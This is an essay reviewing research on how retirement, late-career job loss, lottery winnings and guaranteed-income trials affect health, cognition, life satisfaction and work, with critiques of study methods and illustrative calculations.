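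Counts can still help show whether retirement ever harms health. If retirement never affected anyone's health, chance would produce about 8 significantly harmful results out of 308, and Filomena and Picchio found 36. Some of these probably come from weak methods. Of the 19 estimates that relied on tracking the same people over time, without using a pension rule or something similar, 7 showed harm and 1 showed a benefit. People who fall ill between two interviews and then retire would produce this pattern. But weak methods are unlikely to explain all the harmful results, since 22 of them came from studies that used pension ages or other rules.

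Filomena and Picchio find an average partial correlation of 0.001 between retirement and better health, which is barely distinguishable from zero and far below what economists call small. The average gives most weight to the largest samples, which are mainly official registers of deaths and hospital care. The typical mortality estimate uses about 290,000 observations, compared with 13,000 for mental health. For people who retire at the standard age, the predicted correlations are a little higher for mental health (0.010) and self-rated health (0.013).

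These figures may also understate real effects. Pension ages explain only a small part of who retires and when, so estimates based on them are imprecise, and the formula for a partial correlation turns an imprecise estimate into a low correlation. For example, Yemiscigil and colleagues estimate that retirement raises people's sense of purpose by 0.32 SD, a substantial change, but with their sample size and margin of error this becomes a correlation of only 0.017. More than two-thirds of the estimates in the meta-analysis come from designs with this problem. The average is therefore good evidence against large, widespread harm, but weaker evidence that retirement has no effect.

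Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions. Van Ours (2022) writes in *How Retirement Affects Mental Health, Cognitive Skills and Mortality* that results are "all over the place", but that mental health seems to improve on average and death rates do not change. He also reports a decline in cognitive skills, which the next section examines.

### Does retirement shorten lives?

*The mortality effects of retirement* (Fitzpatrick and Moore, 2018) gives the clearest evidence from the United States that retirement may harm health. Using exact dates of birth and death for the whole US population, it found that men's death rate rose by 2 percent just after they turned 62, when about a third of Americans immediately claim their pension. The change for women was smaller and too imprecise to interpret.

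A 2 percent rise in deaths among all men implies a larger rise among those whose behavior changed. If all the extra deaths were among the 17 in 100 who retired because of the rule, their death rate rose by about 12 percent. Claiming the pension may also matter, for instance because men spend the new money on drink. In that case, the extra deaths could be spread over the third who claim, and their death rate would have risen by about 6 percent.

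During a steel crisis in 1988, the Austrian government extended unemployment benefits from 30 weeks to as many as 209 for people aged 50 or over with long careers in badly affected regions. Together with existing schemes for older workers, this allowed men there to leave work for good at 55 instead of about 58. *Fatal Attraction?* (Kuhn, Staubli and colleagues, 2020) compared eligible workers with similar workers in other regions. The reform led eligible men to retire 5.5 months earlier on average. For each year of earlier retirement, men's risk of premature death rose by 5.5 percent and their lives were 2.2 months shorter. The paper found no significant effect on women.

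The size of the Austrian estimate is less certain than its direction. Kuhn, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2014), a draft with the same main title, had put the increase in deaths before 67 at 13 percent among blue-collar men. *Early Retirement and Mortality Rates of Blue-Collar Men* (2018), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the increase in deaths before 73 at 6.8 percent among all men.

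Elsewhere, early retirement seems to have lengthened lives. *The causal effect of retirement on mortality* (Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink, 2017) studied Dutch civil servants who unexpectedly got a brief chance to retire early. Men who retired because of this offer were 2.6 percentage points less likely to die within five years. By contrast, the same economists' study of Dutch firm closures, discussed in the previous section, found more deaths after sudden closures. In Sweden, the armed forces offered officers retirement from 55 instead of the usual 60. *Early retirement and post-retirement health* (Hallberg, Johansson and Josephson, 2015) found that this offer reduced both deaths and hospital care.

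### Smoking, sex, heavy work or being pushed out?

Kuhn, Wuellrich and Zweimüller attribute about a third of the extra deaths among the Austrian men directly to smoking and heavy drinking. In the 2014 draft, heart disease, alcohol-related disease and vehicle injuries made up 78 percent of the extra deaths but only 24 percent of all deaths in the sample. They found the loss of income too small to explain the result. But the retired Swedish officers also had time to smoke and drink, so these habits don't explain why early retirement was dangerous for the Austrians and apparently healthy for the officers.

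Sex matters, but it can't explain the disagreement either. In both the American and the Austrian data, deaths clearly increased only among men. The Austrian reform brought women's retirement forward by 8.5 months, more than men's, so a smaller change in retirement age can't explain why deaths didn't clearly increase among women. *The impact of retirement on blood pressure*, which used a nationwide survey in China, found that retirement raised men's blood pressure, which would increase their risk of heart disease. But the Dutch civil servants who lived longer were also men.

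Another possibility is that retirement helps people whose work was wearing them out. *Does the time spent in retirement improve health?* partly supports this. Among men who had done manual work, each additional year of retirement lowered the rate of cardiovascular disease by 21 percent. For middle- and upper-class men, the estimated reduction was 7 percent, but the confidence interval ranged from a clear benefit to a clear harm. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

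The Austrian results suggest the opposite. According to the NBER summary, an additional year of early retirement raised blue-collar men's probability of dying before 73 by 1.91 percentage points, about the same as for men overall. Among men who had previously taken sick leave, the increase was 3.45 points. If relief from demanding work were the main factor, these men should have benefited most. Filomena and Picchio found no difference between blue- and white-collar workers, but only 40 of their 308 estimates separate the two.

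Being pushed out of work is the explanation that best fits the evidence. The Austrian scheme was formally unemployment insurance, in regions where employers were cutting jobs, while people could refuse the Dutch and Swedish offers. In the 2014 draft, Kuhn, Wuellrich and Zweimüller used the rules on severance pay to separate men who had probably lost their jobs from men who had probably chosen to leave. Only the involuntary exits seemed to raise mortality. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because severance pay is an indirect sign of who had a choice, and employers may have been more likely to dismiss men in poor health.

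This explanation fits the rise in deaths at 62 in the United States less well, because nobody has to claim a pension at that age. Some of the men may still have had little choice about retiring. Chan and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 percent of retirees feel forced out, which is consistent with this, but death records do not show who wanted to retire.

### Does it matter whether people choose to retire?

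Filomena and Picchio predict slightly worse health after mandatory or involuntary retirement, whichever outcome researchers measure. The predicted correlations, from −0.013 to −0.029, are small but larger in size than the benefits of retiring at the standard age.

The evidence behind this prediction is thin. Only 32 of the 308 estimates concern mandatory or involuntary retirement. Of those, 8 show harm and 7 show a benefit. The category also combines people whose contracts require them to retire at 65, who may have looked forward to it for years, with people pressured to leave at 58, who may have wanted to work another decade.

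In a meta-analysis by Li and colleagues (2021), summarised by Filomena and Picchio, involuntary retirement was also more strongly associated with depressive symptoms than voluntary or standard retirement. Selection probably explains part of this difference, since many people who retire against their will do so because they are ill. Depressed people may also be more likely to remember their retirement as forced.

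Having to keep working seems to harm people who want to retire about as much as having to retire harms people who want to work, according to a 2015 review by Bassanini and Caroli that Filomena and Picchio cite. If so, the harm comes at least partly from losing control over the decision, and a job does not protect the health of someone who wants to leave it.

### Life satisfaction after retirement

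On average, life satisfaction changes much less when people retire than when they lose a job. In *Changes of life satisfaction in the transition to retirement*, Pinquart and Schindler (2007) followed 1,456 people in the German household panel and identified three typical paths. In the largest group, satisfaction rose very slightly at retirement, but the rise soon faded. A smaller group became less satisfied when they retired but then held steady or recovered. Another small group became much more satisfied at first, although their satisfaction was declining overall. The groups differed in health, marital status and whether people had been unemployed before they retired (see the later section on why unemployment hurts).

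Following people in this way shows what happened around retirement, but not always what caused it. According to Yemiscigil and colleagues, a study by Gorry and colleagues (2018) instead used the ages at which Americans become eligible for pensions, and found that retirement increased life satisfaction. This result applies to people who stop working when a pension becomes available, so life satisfaction could still decline among people who leave earlier because they are ill.

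Having a partner may affect who benefits. In *The Mental Health Effects of Retirement*, Picchio and van Ours used the Dutch pension age and found that retirement improved the mental health of men with partners and of their partners. Single men's mental health got worse, and women's retirement hardly affected either partner. Loneliness seemed to explain part of the pattern, which is plausible because a man who lives alone may lose most of his daily conversation when he leaves work.

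The recent European study gives this idea less support, because its estimates for people who lived alone and people who lived with someone did not differ significantly. The study could have missed a real difference, since detecting a gap between two groups takes far more data than detecting an average effect. For now, it is reasonable to think single men are at higher risk, but the evidence does not establish that retirement harms them in general.

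### Can people find more purpose after they stop?

Many people would expect retirement to harm purpose most, since a pension replaces income but not the feeling of being needed. In *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, Best and Hill (2020) found that fully retired people in a Hawaiian sample of 558 reported less purpose than people who were still working. Partly retired people did not differ from workers, so keeping a few hours of work might be enough to preserve purpose. But perhaps people with a strong sense of purpose are less willing to stop working completely, which would also explain the difference.

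Yemiscigil and colleagues found that the estimated effect of retirement on sense of purpose depended heavily on the method. They measured purpose with seven statements, such as "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life", which people rated from 1 to 6. When they compared retirees with workers and adjusted for age, retirees scored 0.21 SD lower. When they compared people's answers with their own earlier interviews, the gap shrank to 0.08 SD. When they also used pension ages, retirement instead raised purpose by 0.32 SD, or about 0.3 points on the six-point scale.

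They explain the reversal by events such as illness and bereavement, which can reduce a person's sense of purpose and also lead them to retire. Money probably doesn't explain the gain, which was almost as large, at 0.29 SD, after they adjusted for income, health and marriage. Stevenson's comparisons across countries also show that purpose has little connection with income.

The size of the gain is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.57 SD. The gain was clearest in the first four years after retirement. Among people retired for four to eight years, the estimate was 0.20 SD and could have been zero. The researchers asked about purpose only every four years, so they could not really compare people a month on either side of a birthday, and their result depends on correctly modelling how purpose changes with age.

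Yemiscigil and colleagues conclude that the gain came from poorer workers who left jobs they disliked. They base this on who retired because of the rule at 62. Those people were 44 percent less likely than the sample as a whole to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, 48 percent less likely to have had above-average earnings, and 36 percent less likely to have a degree. The last figure means that reaching 62 moved about 11 in every 100 graduates into retirement, compared with 17 in 100 people overall.

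This shows that such workers were overrepresented among the people the estimate is based on. The study did not estimate the effect separately for rich and poor, so it doesn't show whether these workers' sense of purpose rose more than anyone else's. The result also reflects people who retired because they reached the full pension age, who had fairly typical jobs and incomes.

That interpretation is still plausible. Someone who cleans offices at night may find more meaning in looking after a grandchild, while a doctor may struggle to replace the meaning she found in medicine. But the sample also leaves out everyone who was unemployed, disabled or otherwise out of the labor force at any of the interviews, so the gain in purpose applies to people who went more or less directly from a job to a pension.

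## Does the mind decline faster when work stops?

Retirement can improve people's mood and still be bad for their memory. Many researchers expect memory to suffer because of the "use it or lose it" hypothesis, which holds that mental abilities weaken when people stop using them. A job makes people remember names, solve problems and deal with others whether they feel like it or not. *Mental Retirement* (Rohwedder and Willis, 2009 working paper, published in a journal in 2010) proposed two ways in which retirement could speed up decline. Daily life may become less stimulating, and people who expect to retire soon have less reason to keep learning at work, so the decline could start before they leave.

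According to a related theory, cognitive reserve, decades of demanding activity make the brain better at working around damage. The two theories can lead to different predictions about the same person. Under "use it or lose it", an engineer's mind should decline more after retirement than that of someone who leaves a monotonous job, unless she finds something equally demanding to do. If reserve matters more, her career should protect her after she retires.

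Retirement could also help the mind. Stress, night shifts and long hours of sitting are all linked to cognitive decline, and retired people have more time for exercise and friends. They don't necessarily use it that way, however, and Americans aged 65 to 74 watch about four hours of television a day. A third possibility is selection, in which people whose memory is already failing may leave work early.

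### What the tests measure

Most studies use the word-recall test described in the first section, which has a maximum score of 20. It measures episodic memory, or memory for particular experiences, which is especially sensitive to ageing. Psychologists class recall and quick reasoning as fluid abilities, and accumulated knowledge, such as vocabulary, as crystallized. The subtraction and counting tests mostly measure concentration and mental speed, because people have to keep a running total in mind while they work out the next step.

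*Late-Career Unemployment and Cognitive Abilities* (Freise, Schmitz and Westphal, 2022), a paper from the German research institute RWI, reports an average score of 10.5 words (SD 3.3) in a European sample of people aged 50 and over. Scores barely differed by age among people in their fifties, but were about 0.08 words lower per year of age among people in their sixties and 0.15 words lower among people in their seventies. A loss of one word is therefore equivalent to about 12 years of ageing for someone in their sixties.

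People recalled almost half a word more the second time they took the test, so a study that doesn't account for this practice effect can miss several years of decline.

### Do people remember more in countries where they retire later?

Rohwedder and Willis compared people in their early sixties in the United States, England and 11 other European countries. According to The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, 65 to 70 percent of men that age were still working in the United States, England and Denmark, compared with 38 percent in Spain and 10 to 20 percent in France and Italy. Average memory scores were higher in countries where a larger share of people worked, and the relationship was roughly linear. Americans recalled about 11 words and the French about 8.

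Retirement can't explain most of that gap. The two countries' scores differ by 3 words, and their employment rates differ by about 50 percentage points. If retirement were the only cause, each retired person would have lost 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 words, which is equivalent to about 75 years of ageing at the rate typical of people in their sixties.

Rohwedder and Willis used differences in pension ages, rather than this raw comparison, to estimate the effect, and still found a large and immediate loss of memory. But this method can't remove other differences between countries. Spain had more older men in work than France or Italy but the lowest scores of the three, a little over 6 words. Many older Spaniards had little schooling, and Rohwedder and Willis adjusted only for age. Bingley and Martinello (2013) later showed that differences in education had greatly inflated their estimate. Coe and Zamarro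 (2011) compared European countries, adjusting for education, and found no significant effect.

### Following the same people past retirement

Bonsang, Adam and Perelman (2012) tracked individual Americans' scores over time in the Health and Retirement Study, again using pension ages to isolate the effect of retirement. According to the systematic review *The impact of retirement on age related cognitive decline*, retirement reduced memory scores by about 10 percent, or about one fewer word recalled (0.3 standard deviations). Most of the loss came soon after people retired.

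Later studies more often found that the loss builds up slowly. Mazzonna and Peracchi (2017) estimated a loss of 0.06 SD for each year of retirement in Europe. Schmitz and Westphal's *The dynamic and heterogeneous effects of retirement on cognitive decline* (2021) covers continental Europe, England and the United States. Its estimate of the average loss started near zero and reached about one word after ten years, or 0.03 SD a year.

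The highest recent estimate comes from a study of a German reform that raised the early retirement age for women from 60 to 63. In *Retirement and cognitive abilities*, Bergschneider, Kottmann and colleagues (2026) found that each additional year of retirement reduced women's fluid abilities by about 0.13 SD and left their crystallized abilities unchanged. The women also had fewer diagnoses of high blood pressure, depression and sleep problems. This suggests that the rival theories can both be partly right, since retirement seems to have improved the women's health while their memory got worse. Diagnoses of cognitive disorders had not increased by the time the women were 63 to 67.

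Even fluid abilities don't all change in the same way. *Retirement and cognitive development*, from Netspar, found that mental speed declined more in retirees than in people who kept working, but mental flexibility declined less. Each difference was equivalent to five or six years of ageing.

A recent multi-country study contradicts most of this work. In *Heterogeneity in the association between retirement and cognitive function*, Sato, Noguchi and Inoue (2025) analysed 7,432 people in 19 countries and estimated that retirement raised recall by 1.35 words, or 0.42 SD (confidence interval 0.31 to 2.38 words). They found no difference when they compared retirees with similar workers without using pension ages. They think this is because people in poor health retire earlier, which would hide a benefit of retirement in the simple comparison.

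That explanation is possible, but the result depends on the assumption that reaching pension age affects memory only through retirement. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that people who expect to retire soon may start exercising or feel less depressed beforehand. They also tested memory only about two years after recording who had retired, so their result may not rule out a slow decline later. Nishimura and colleagues (2018), whose review they cite, re-ran earlier studies and found that the choice of statistical method was a key reason the results conflicted.

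In *Retirement and Cognitive Function in Later Life*, White, Arp and Coe (2025) reviewed 62 studies and concluded that most find either no effect of retirement on cognition or a negative one. The evidence best fits little change in the first year or two and then a small additional loss each year, probably less than 0.1 SD, at least among people who retire when a pension becomes available.

### Do manual and office workers differ?

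Some early studies suggested that retirement is good for the minds of manual workers. In *The Effect of Retirement on Cognitive Functioning*, Coe, von Gaudecker and colleagues (2012) studied older American men whose employers had offered them good terms to retire early within a limited period. Because men receive such offers at different ages, the researchers could separate the effect of years in retirement from that of aging. They found no significant effect on white-collar workers and a positive effect on blue-collar workers. Mazzonna and Peracchi likewise found that people who left very physically demanding jobs gained half an SD immediately. If they then declined at the average rate of 0.06 SD a year, the gain would last about eight years.

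A plausible explanation is that people who leave exhausting or monotonous work have more time and energy for interesting things. But newer studies suggest that people leaving such work fare worse than other retirees. Sato and colleagues found that professionals benefited more from retirement than manual workers. Arnhold (2026), in *Retirement Effects on Cognitive Functioning*, classified Europeans by the jobs they held between the ages of 15 and 50. Retirement reduced recall by 0.53 words among men whose careers had been in simpler full-time jobs. Among men with complex full-time jobs, the estimated loss was 0.25 words and could have been due to chance.

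The gap between Arnhold's two groups is uncertain, and it nearly disappears over time. Both groups lost about 0.09 words for each year of retirement. Arnhold also found that retirement improved memory by 0.88 words among men who had mostly worked part-time, but that group included only 186 men.

In *Effect of retirement on cognitive function*, a study of 3,433 British civil servants, verbal memory declined 38 percent faster after retirement than before. Senior staff declined more slowly than junior staff while they were working but lost this advantage once they retired. These results fit "use it or lose it" better than cognitive reserve. By contrast, the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Postponed Retirement Slows Cognitive Decline* (2021) reports that working until 67 slowed Americans' decline regardless of their occupation.

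These studies don't all measure the same feature of a job. Nursing is physically heavy and mentally complex, so a nurse could count as a manual worker in one study and a skilled worker in another. For now, occupation and sex are both poor guides to how retirement will affect a person's memory. *The effect of retirement on elderly cognitive functioning* (Atalay, Barrett and Staneva, 2019) found a significant decline in Australia only among men, while some studies of other countries found larger losses among women.

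### Losing a job after 50

Freise and colleagues followed 3,183 Europeans who became unemployed between the ages of 50 and 65 and compared them with 19,435 people who had kept their jobs. Unemployed people recalled about one word fewer than others of a similar age, but most of that gap existed before they lost their jobs. When the researchers compared people with their own earlier scores, they found a loss of no more than 0.2 words over eight to ten years, which could easily be due to chance.

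In the same analysis of 623 people whose workplace had closed, the average loss was again between 0.1 and 0.2 words, and the confidence interval ruled out an average loss of more than about 0.5 words, or 0.15 SD. This is fairly strong evidence against large, general harm. The same data showed a clear short-term rise in depression, so the study could detect harm from unemployment. Results were somewhat more negative for England, but still not significant, and even closer to zero for the United States.

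These people were unemployed for a median of 1.3 years. About two years after they were first recorded as unemployed, 39 percent were working again and a quarter had retired. Those who had retired recalled about half a word less after roughly nine years, which resembles the slow decline in the retirement studies. Freise and colleagues suggest that unemployment harms memory mainly by leading people to retire earlier. They are cautious about this because people whose memory was already getting worse may have been more likely to retire than to look for another job.

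### What happens to men's minds when local industries shrink?

*Does Employment Slow Cognitive Decline?* (Kouchekinia, Neumark and Bruckner, 2026) used 12 waves of the Health and Retirement Study, from 1996 to 2018, and found that a fall in demand for workers led to substantial cognitive decline among men aged 51 to 64. More than 32 percent of American men in that age group are not working.

To get around selection, Kouchekinia and colleagues predicted changes in employment from the mix of industries in each local labour market:

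predicted local growth = sum of (industry's share of local jobs × its national growth rate)

Suppose car makers provide 30 percent of the jobs in one area and 5 percent in another. Nationally, employment in the car industry falls by 20 percent, while employment in all other industries grows by 2 percent. The formula predicts that total employment will fall by 4.6 percent in the first area and rise by 0.9 percent in the second. A man in the first area is more likely to be out of work, however good his memory is. Economists call this predicted change a shift-share or Bartik instrument.

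The researchers' column, *Increasing Employment in Pre-Retirement Years Slows Cognitive Decline*, reports that people in the areas with the weakest employment growth had the same average scores in their early fifties as people elsewhere. By their seventies, they scored one point lower on the study's 27-point scale than people in the areas with the strongest growth. The equal starting scores suggest that the weaker areas did not simply have people with worse memories to begin with.

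The share of men in work falls by 18 percentage points between the ages of 51 and 61. Kouchekinia and colleagues calculate that halving this fall would raise men's average score by 0.1 SD, about as much as men's scores normally decline over those ten years.

An average gain of 0.1 SD sounds modest, but only 9 in every 100 men would have a different job status. If they account for the whole gain, each of them must gain

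0.1 ÷ 0.09 = 1.1 SD

A loss that large would move a man from the middle to below about 87 percent of men his age. It would be 11 times the normal decline between ages 51 and 61, and more than seven times the largest average loss after plant closures that is consistent with Freise and colleagues' results.

Some of this difference could be real. Many of the Europeans who lost their jobs soon found new ones, while some American men in declining areas may never have worked again. But if men leave work at a steady rate between 51 and 61, those who have left by 61 have been out for an average of five years. Even at the German rate of 0.13 SD a year, they would have lost only 0.65 SD. Men who depend on a shrinking local industry may be more vulnerable, perhaps because they have less education or fewer savings, but the effect would have to be extraordinarily strong to explain the rest of the difference.

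It seems more likely that regional decline also harms people's minds in other ways. Men who keep their jobs may take pay cuts or worry for years about the next layoff. Their wives may lose work, local clinics may close, and drinking or drug use may increase. If any of these lowers the scores of men who are still working, the calculation wrongly attributes that harm to the 9 in 100 whose job status changed. Suppose losing work lowers a man's score by 0.3 SD. The 9 men would then account for 0.027 SD of the 0.1 SD average change, and the remaining three-quarters or so would have come from something else. Paying employers to keep those men in work would then raise the average score much less than the calculation implies.

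Kouchekinia and colleagues say their checks support the estimate for men aged 51 to 64. But they can't tell which aspects of work, or of losing it, affect cognition, and they expect the effect to vary with the job and the person. The method works less well for women, who tend to work in industries where demand varies little between areas, and for older people, who often stop working for reasons unrelated to local demand. The researchers also want others to replicate the findings and warn against drawing strong policy conclusions from so little evidence. Neumark was less cautious when he told Fortune (2026) that the results were a reason to think about the consequences of "a really large-scale decline in employment".

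### Which parts of work matter, and does age?

If work does protect memory, the reason could be difficult tasks, conversation with colleagues, or having to get up and be somewhere. Most studies record a person's occupation but not what they did all day, before or after they stopped. In a Japanese study, Mizuochi and Raymo (2022) found that cognition suffered only among people who partly retired but stayed with the same employer. Full retirement had no clear effect. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of "use it or lose it", because the people who retired fully had given up all their paid tasks.

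Evidence on people under 50 is scarcer still, because the main panels recruit people from about that age. The closest substitute comes from Ireland, where the marriage bar once forced many women to leave their jobs when they married. Mosca and Wright (2018), in *Effect of Retirement on Cognition*, used this rule to study women who had left work long before pension age, and found that each additional year out of work slightly reduced their cognitive scores in later life. But these women may have little in common with a 35-year-old who loses a job today, because they lived at a time when people expected wives to stay at home, and many had households and children to look after.

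Freise and colleagues explicitly make no claim about people under 50. Even a good study of younger workers might find no effect for a long time, because word recall normally changes little before 60. Researchers would need more sensitive tests, or would need to follow people who lost their jobs at 35 until they turned 60.

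## What happens to people who no longer need a wage?

A laid-off worker loses a job and an income at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from each. Lottery winners and people in cash trials gain money and can keep their jobs, so studying them helps isolate the effect of money. The extra money makes people somewhat more satisfied with their lives, and among lottery winners this lasts for more than a decade, but few people in either group quit work because of it.

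### The famous study of 22 winners

In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 people who had won large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas. The winners did not rate their past, present or expected future happiness significantly higher than the comparison group did. The study became a standard example of hedonic adaptation, the idea that people's aspirations rise with their circumstances until a gain no longer makes them happier.

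If people adapted completely to extra money, no payment could make up for a lost job in the long run. But the study of 44 lottery winners and neighbours was far too small to show that they do. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018) converts the study's result into a gain of 0.014 SD per $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. The average prize was $1.18 million in 2011 prices, which implies a gain of about 0.17 SD for the average winner (95 percent confidence interval −0.41 to 0.74 SD). The winners could therefore have been much less happy than their neighbours, or happier by about three times the average gap in life satisfaction between unemployed and employed people. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 SD would have taken about 400 people in each group.

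Brickman and his colleagues also drew their comparison group from the phone book, not from people who had bought tickets and lost. Lottery players may have been happier or less happy than their neighbours to begin with.

Some later studies made the opposite error and overestimated the effect. Gardner and Oswald (2007) studied 137 British lottery winners with an average prize of about $8,800. If the effect is proportional to the prize, their estimate implies that $100,000 improves mental health by almost 3 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above more than 99 percent of the population. Lindqvist and colleagues think such studies were too small. When the true effect is tiny, a small study gets a statistically significant result only if chance has greatly exaggerated the effect. They calculate that if the true effects were no larger than their own Swedish data allow, the significant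 results in these studies would be at least five times too large.

### What Swedish lottery prizes did

In 2016, Sweden's national statistics office sent a questionnaire to people who had played one of two lotteries between 5 and 22 years earlier. It received 3,362 responses (69 percent). The covering letter did not mention lotteries, so that people would not answer with their winnings in mind.

In one lottery, Lindqvist and colleagues matched each large winner with four players of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets but had won nothing that month. In the other, scratch-card players who qualified for a television show drew their prizes there, so the researchers could compare people who drew larger and smaller sums under the same rules. They also published their analysis plan before they received the data, so they could not choose outcomes or methods because they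 gave striking results.

| Outcome | Gain per $100,000 won | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 SD | 0.043 to 0.091 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 SD | 0.010 to 0.064 |
| Happiness | 0.016 SD | −0.011 to 0.043 |
| Mental health | 0.013 SD | −0.018 to 0.044 |

The gain in life satisfaction is only 0.07 points on the scale from 0 to 10, but it lasts. Among people who had played at least 11 years earlier, the gain was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000. People who won in different years may differ in other ways, so this result doesn't prove that the benefit grows, but it is hard to reconcile with complete adaptation.

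Better finances seem to explain most of the improvement. Winners were no more satisfied with their health, friends, relatives, home or neighbourhood, and only slightly more satisfied with their spare time. Adjusting for satisfaction with finances shrank the effect on life satisfaction by 73 percent. This adjustment can mislead, because people who feel good about life in general may also rate their finances more highly. But the explanation fits other evidence that these winners mostly spent the money slowly and put much of it into low-risk investments.

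The prizes' effects on happiness and mental health were too small to distinguish from zero. Happiness and life satisfaction were closely correlated (0.86), yet the prizes affected them differently. In an interview with the Swedish Institute for Social Research, Lindqvist suggested that people judge their happiness by how they feel at the moment, and their satisfaction by whether they have what they think they can ask of life. Knabe and colleagues' distinction between daily mood and life satisfaction, described in the first section, leads to a similar prediction.

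The same difference appears in a comparison of the lottery results with ordinary surveys, in which richer people report higher wellbeing on every measure. Winning money affected life satisfaction about as much as expected from those surveys, but its effect on happiness and mental health was only a third of the expected size. Much of the link between income and mood therefore probably has other causes, such as good health, which makes people both more cheerful and better paid.

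Some winners received monthly instalments for 10 to 50 years, and only those who got a lump sum showed clear gains in wellbeing. This is relevant to proposals for a basic income, which would also be paid regularly, but it is weak evidence that regular payments don't work. The comparison was one of 20 between subgroups, and the monthly winners had won larger sums, so each extra dollar may have mattered less to them.

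### How large a prize would make up for unemployment?

Unemployed people score about 0.25 SD lower on life satisfaction, according to the meta-analysis by Gedikli and colleagues. At the Swedish rate, the prize needed to offset this is

0.25 ÷ 0.037 × $100,000 = about $680,000

This would pay about $40,500 a year for 20 years, by the conversion that Lindqvist and colleagues use. The players had earned an average of $35,000 a year before the draw, so the compensation would be larger than a typical salary. Life satisfaction may depend on the percentage rise in income rather than the dollar amount, in which case the Swedish results imply that household income would have to rise by about 94 percent.

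These figures are only illustrative. Uncertainty in the lottery estimate alone gives a range from about $390,000 to $2.6 million. If the true effect of unemployment is 0.1 SD, which the strictest studies make plausible, the central figure falls to $270,000. The calculation also assumes that each additional $100,000 helps as much as the first, which is unlikely.

A more basic problem is that the two numbers describe different situations. The 0.25 SD includes the harm from lost wages, so someone who kept their full former income would need less than that in further compensation, though these data do not show how much less. Most lottery winners received their prize in addition to a wage or a pension. Losing money may also hurt more than gaining the same amount helps, and lottery data cannot show this because no player suffers a large loss.

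For mental health, the same calculation gives about $1.7 million, but the true effect of money could be zero, in which case no prize would be enough.

### Does money buy purpose?

The Swedish questionnaire had no separate measure of purpose. The best evidence on money and purpose is Stevenson's comparison of countries, which uses Gallup's surveys. Average life satisfaction rises by about the same amount with each doubling of income, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 a year adds about as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. The share of people who feel their life has an important purpose or meaning shows no such rise.

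Countries differ in religion, family size and much else, any of which could hide an effect of income on people's sense of purpose. The comparison between countries is also weak evidence of how a change in income would affect one person. But if it is roughly right, a generous payment could restore much of a displaced worker's life satisfaction without improving their sense of purpose.

### Do people quit when they can afford to?

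Swedish lottery winners worked only slightly less after winning. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that winners' earnings fell immediately and stayed lower, by similar amounts for men and women and for people with more and less education. Over the rest of their working lives, a 20-year-old winner would earn 17 cents less for each dollar won, and a 60-year-old 4 cents less, presumably in part because the older winner has fewer working years left.

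In a 2015 version of the paper, Cesarini and colleagues estimated that winners' lifetime earnings fell by an average of 11 cents for each dollar won. At that rate, a $100,000 prize would reduce lifetime earnings by $11,000, less than four months' pay for someone earning $35,000 a year. If many winners had quit for good, the average would be far higher.

Americans seem to respond more strongly. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (2024), Golosov and colleagues matched lottery winners to tax records and estimated that earnings fall by about 50 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income in a given year. A winner who spreads a prize to add $10,000 a year would earn about $5,000 a year less from work. For someone earning $50,000, this is like working half a day less each week.

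Part of the gap between the two countries may come from how researchers calculate the response per dollar. They rarely see how much of a prize a household treats as income for the current year, and assuming a smaller share produces a larger estimate.

Most winners also never faced the choice of whether to give up a wage. Replacing a $35,000 salary for 20 years would take a prize of about $580,000, or somewhat less after accounting for tax on wages. Only 95 of the 3,362 Swedish respondents had won more than $600,000, and 199 had won more than $400,000. About half the respondents also left a question on job satisfaction blank, probably because they had already retired. The lottery studies therefore provide good evidence about the effect of extra money, but very little about life without work.

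### What happened when researchers handed out cash

Trials that pay randomly chosen people a monthly sum are closer to what a government might do than lotteries are, because lottery players choose to play and a prize is an unusual kind of income. The largest recent trial in the United States gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low household incomes, averaging about $29,900 a year, so the $1,000 payments raised household income by about 40 percent.

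Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the payments reduced participants' labour market participation by 3.9 percentage points and their work by one to two hours a week. For each dollar received, household income from other sources fell by about 29 cents. Participants' partners cut their hours by about as much as participants did, whereas Swedish lottery winners reduced their earnings more than their spouses did.

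In this trial, people mostly used the time they gained for leisure, not for the childcare, retraining or search for a better job that supporters of a basic income often hope for. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement, although there were hints that younger participants took more courses. Unemployed participants took slightly longer to find work, but the jobs they found were no better. Extra leisure is still worthwhile if people enjoy it, but it did not make them lastingly happier. Several measures of wellbeing rose in the first year, then returned to the comparison group's level in the second and third.

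Miller and colleagues report the same pattern for health in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024). Stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement then disappeared. Surveys and blood tests showed no benefit to physical health.

Two European trials had more encouraging results. Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people 560 euros a month in 2017 and 2018, whether or not they found work. Near the end of the trial, recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group. They also worked about six days more over a year than the control group. In Germany, a charity and the research institute DIW Berlin gave 122 people 1,200 euros a month for three years. According to results published in 2025, recipients worked about as much as the control group and had higher life satisfaction and better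 mental health.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the quality of the evidence. Only 31 percent of the Finnish recipients and 20 percent of the control group answered the survey. If unhappy recipients were less likely to respond than unhappy people in the control group, that could explain some or all of the half-point gap. The German trial had few recipients, and all its participants had applied for the payments, so those in the control group may have been disappointed. The American trial had 3,000 participants and response rates of 96 to 97 percent in its main surveys, so it should have detected a lasting effect of about 0.1 standard deviations.

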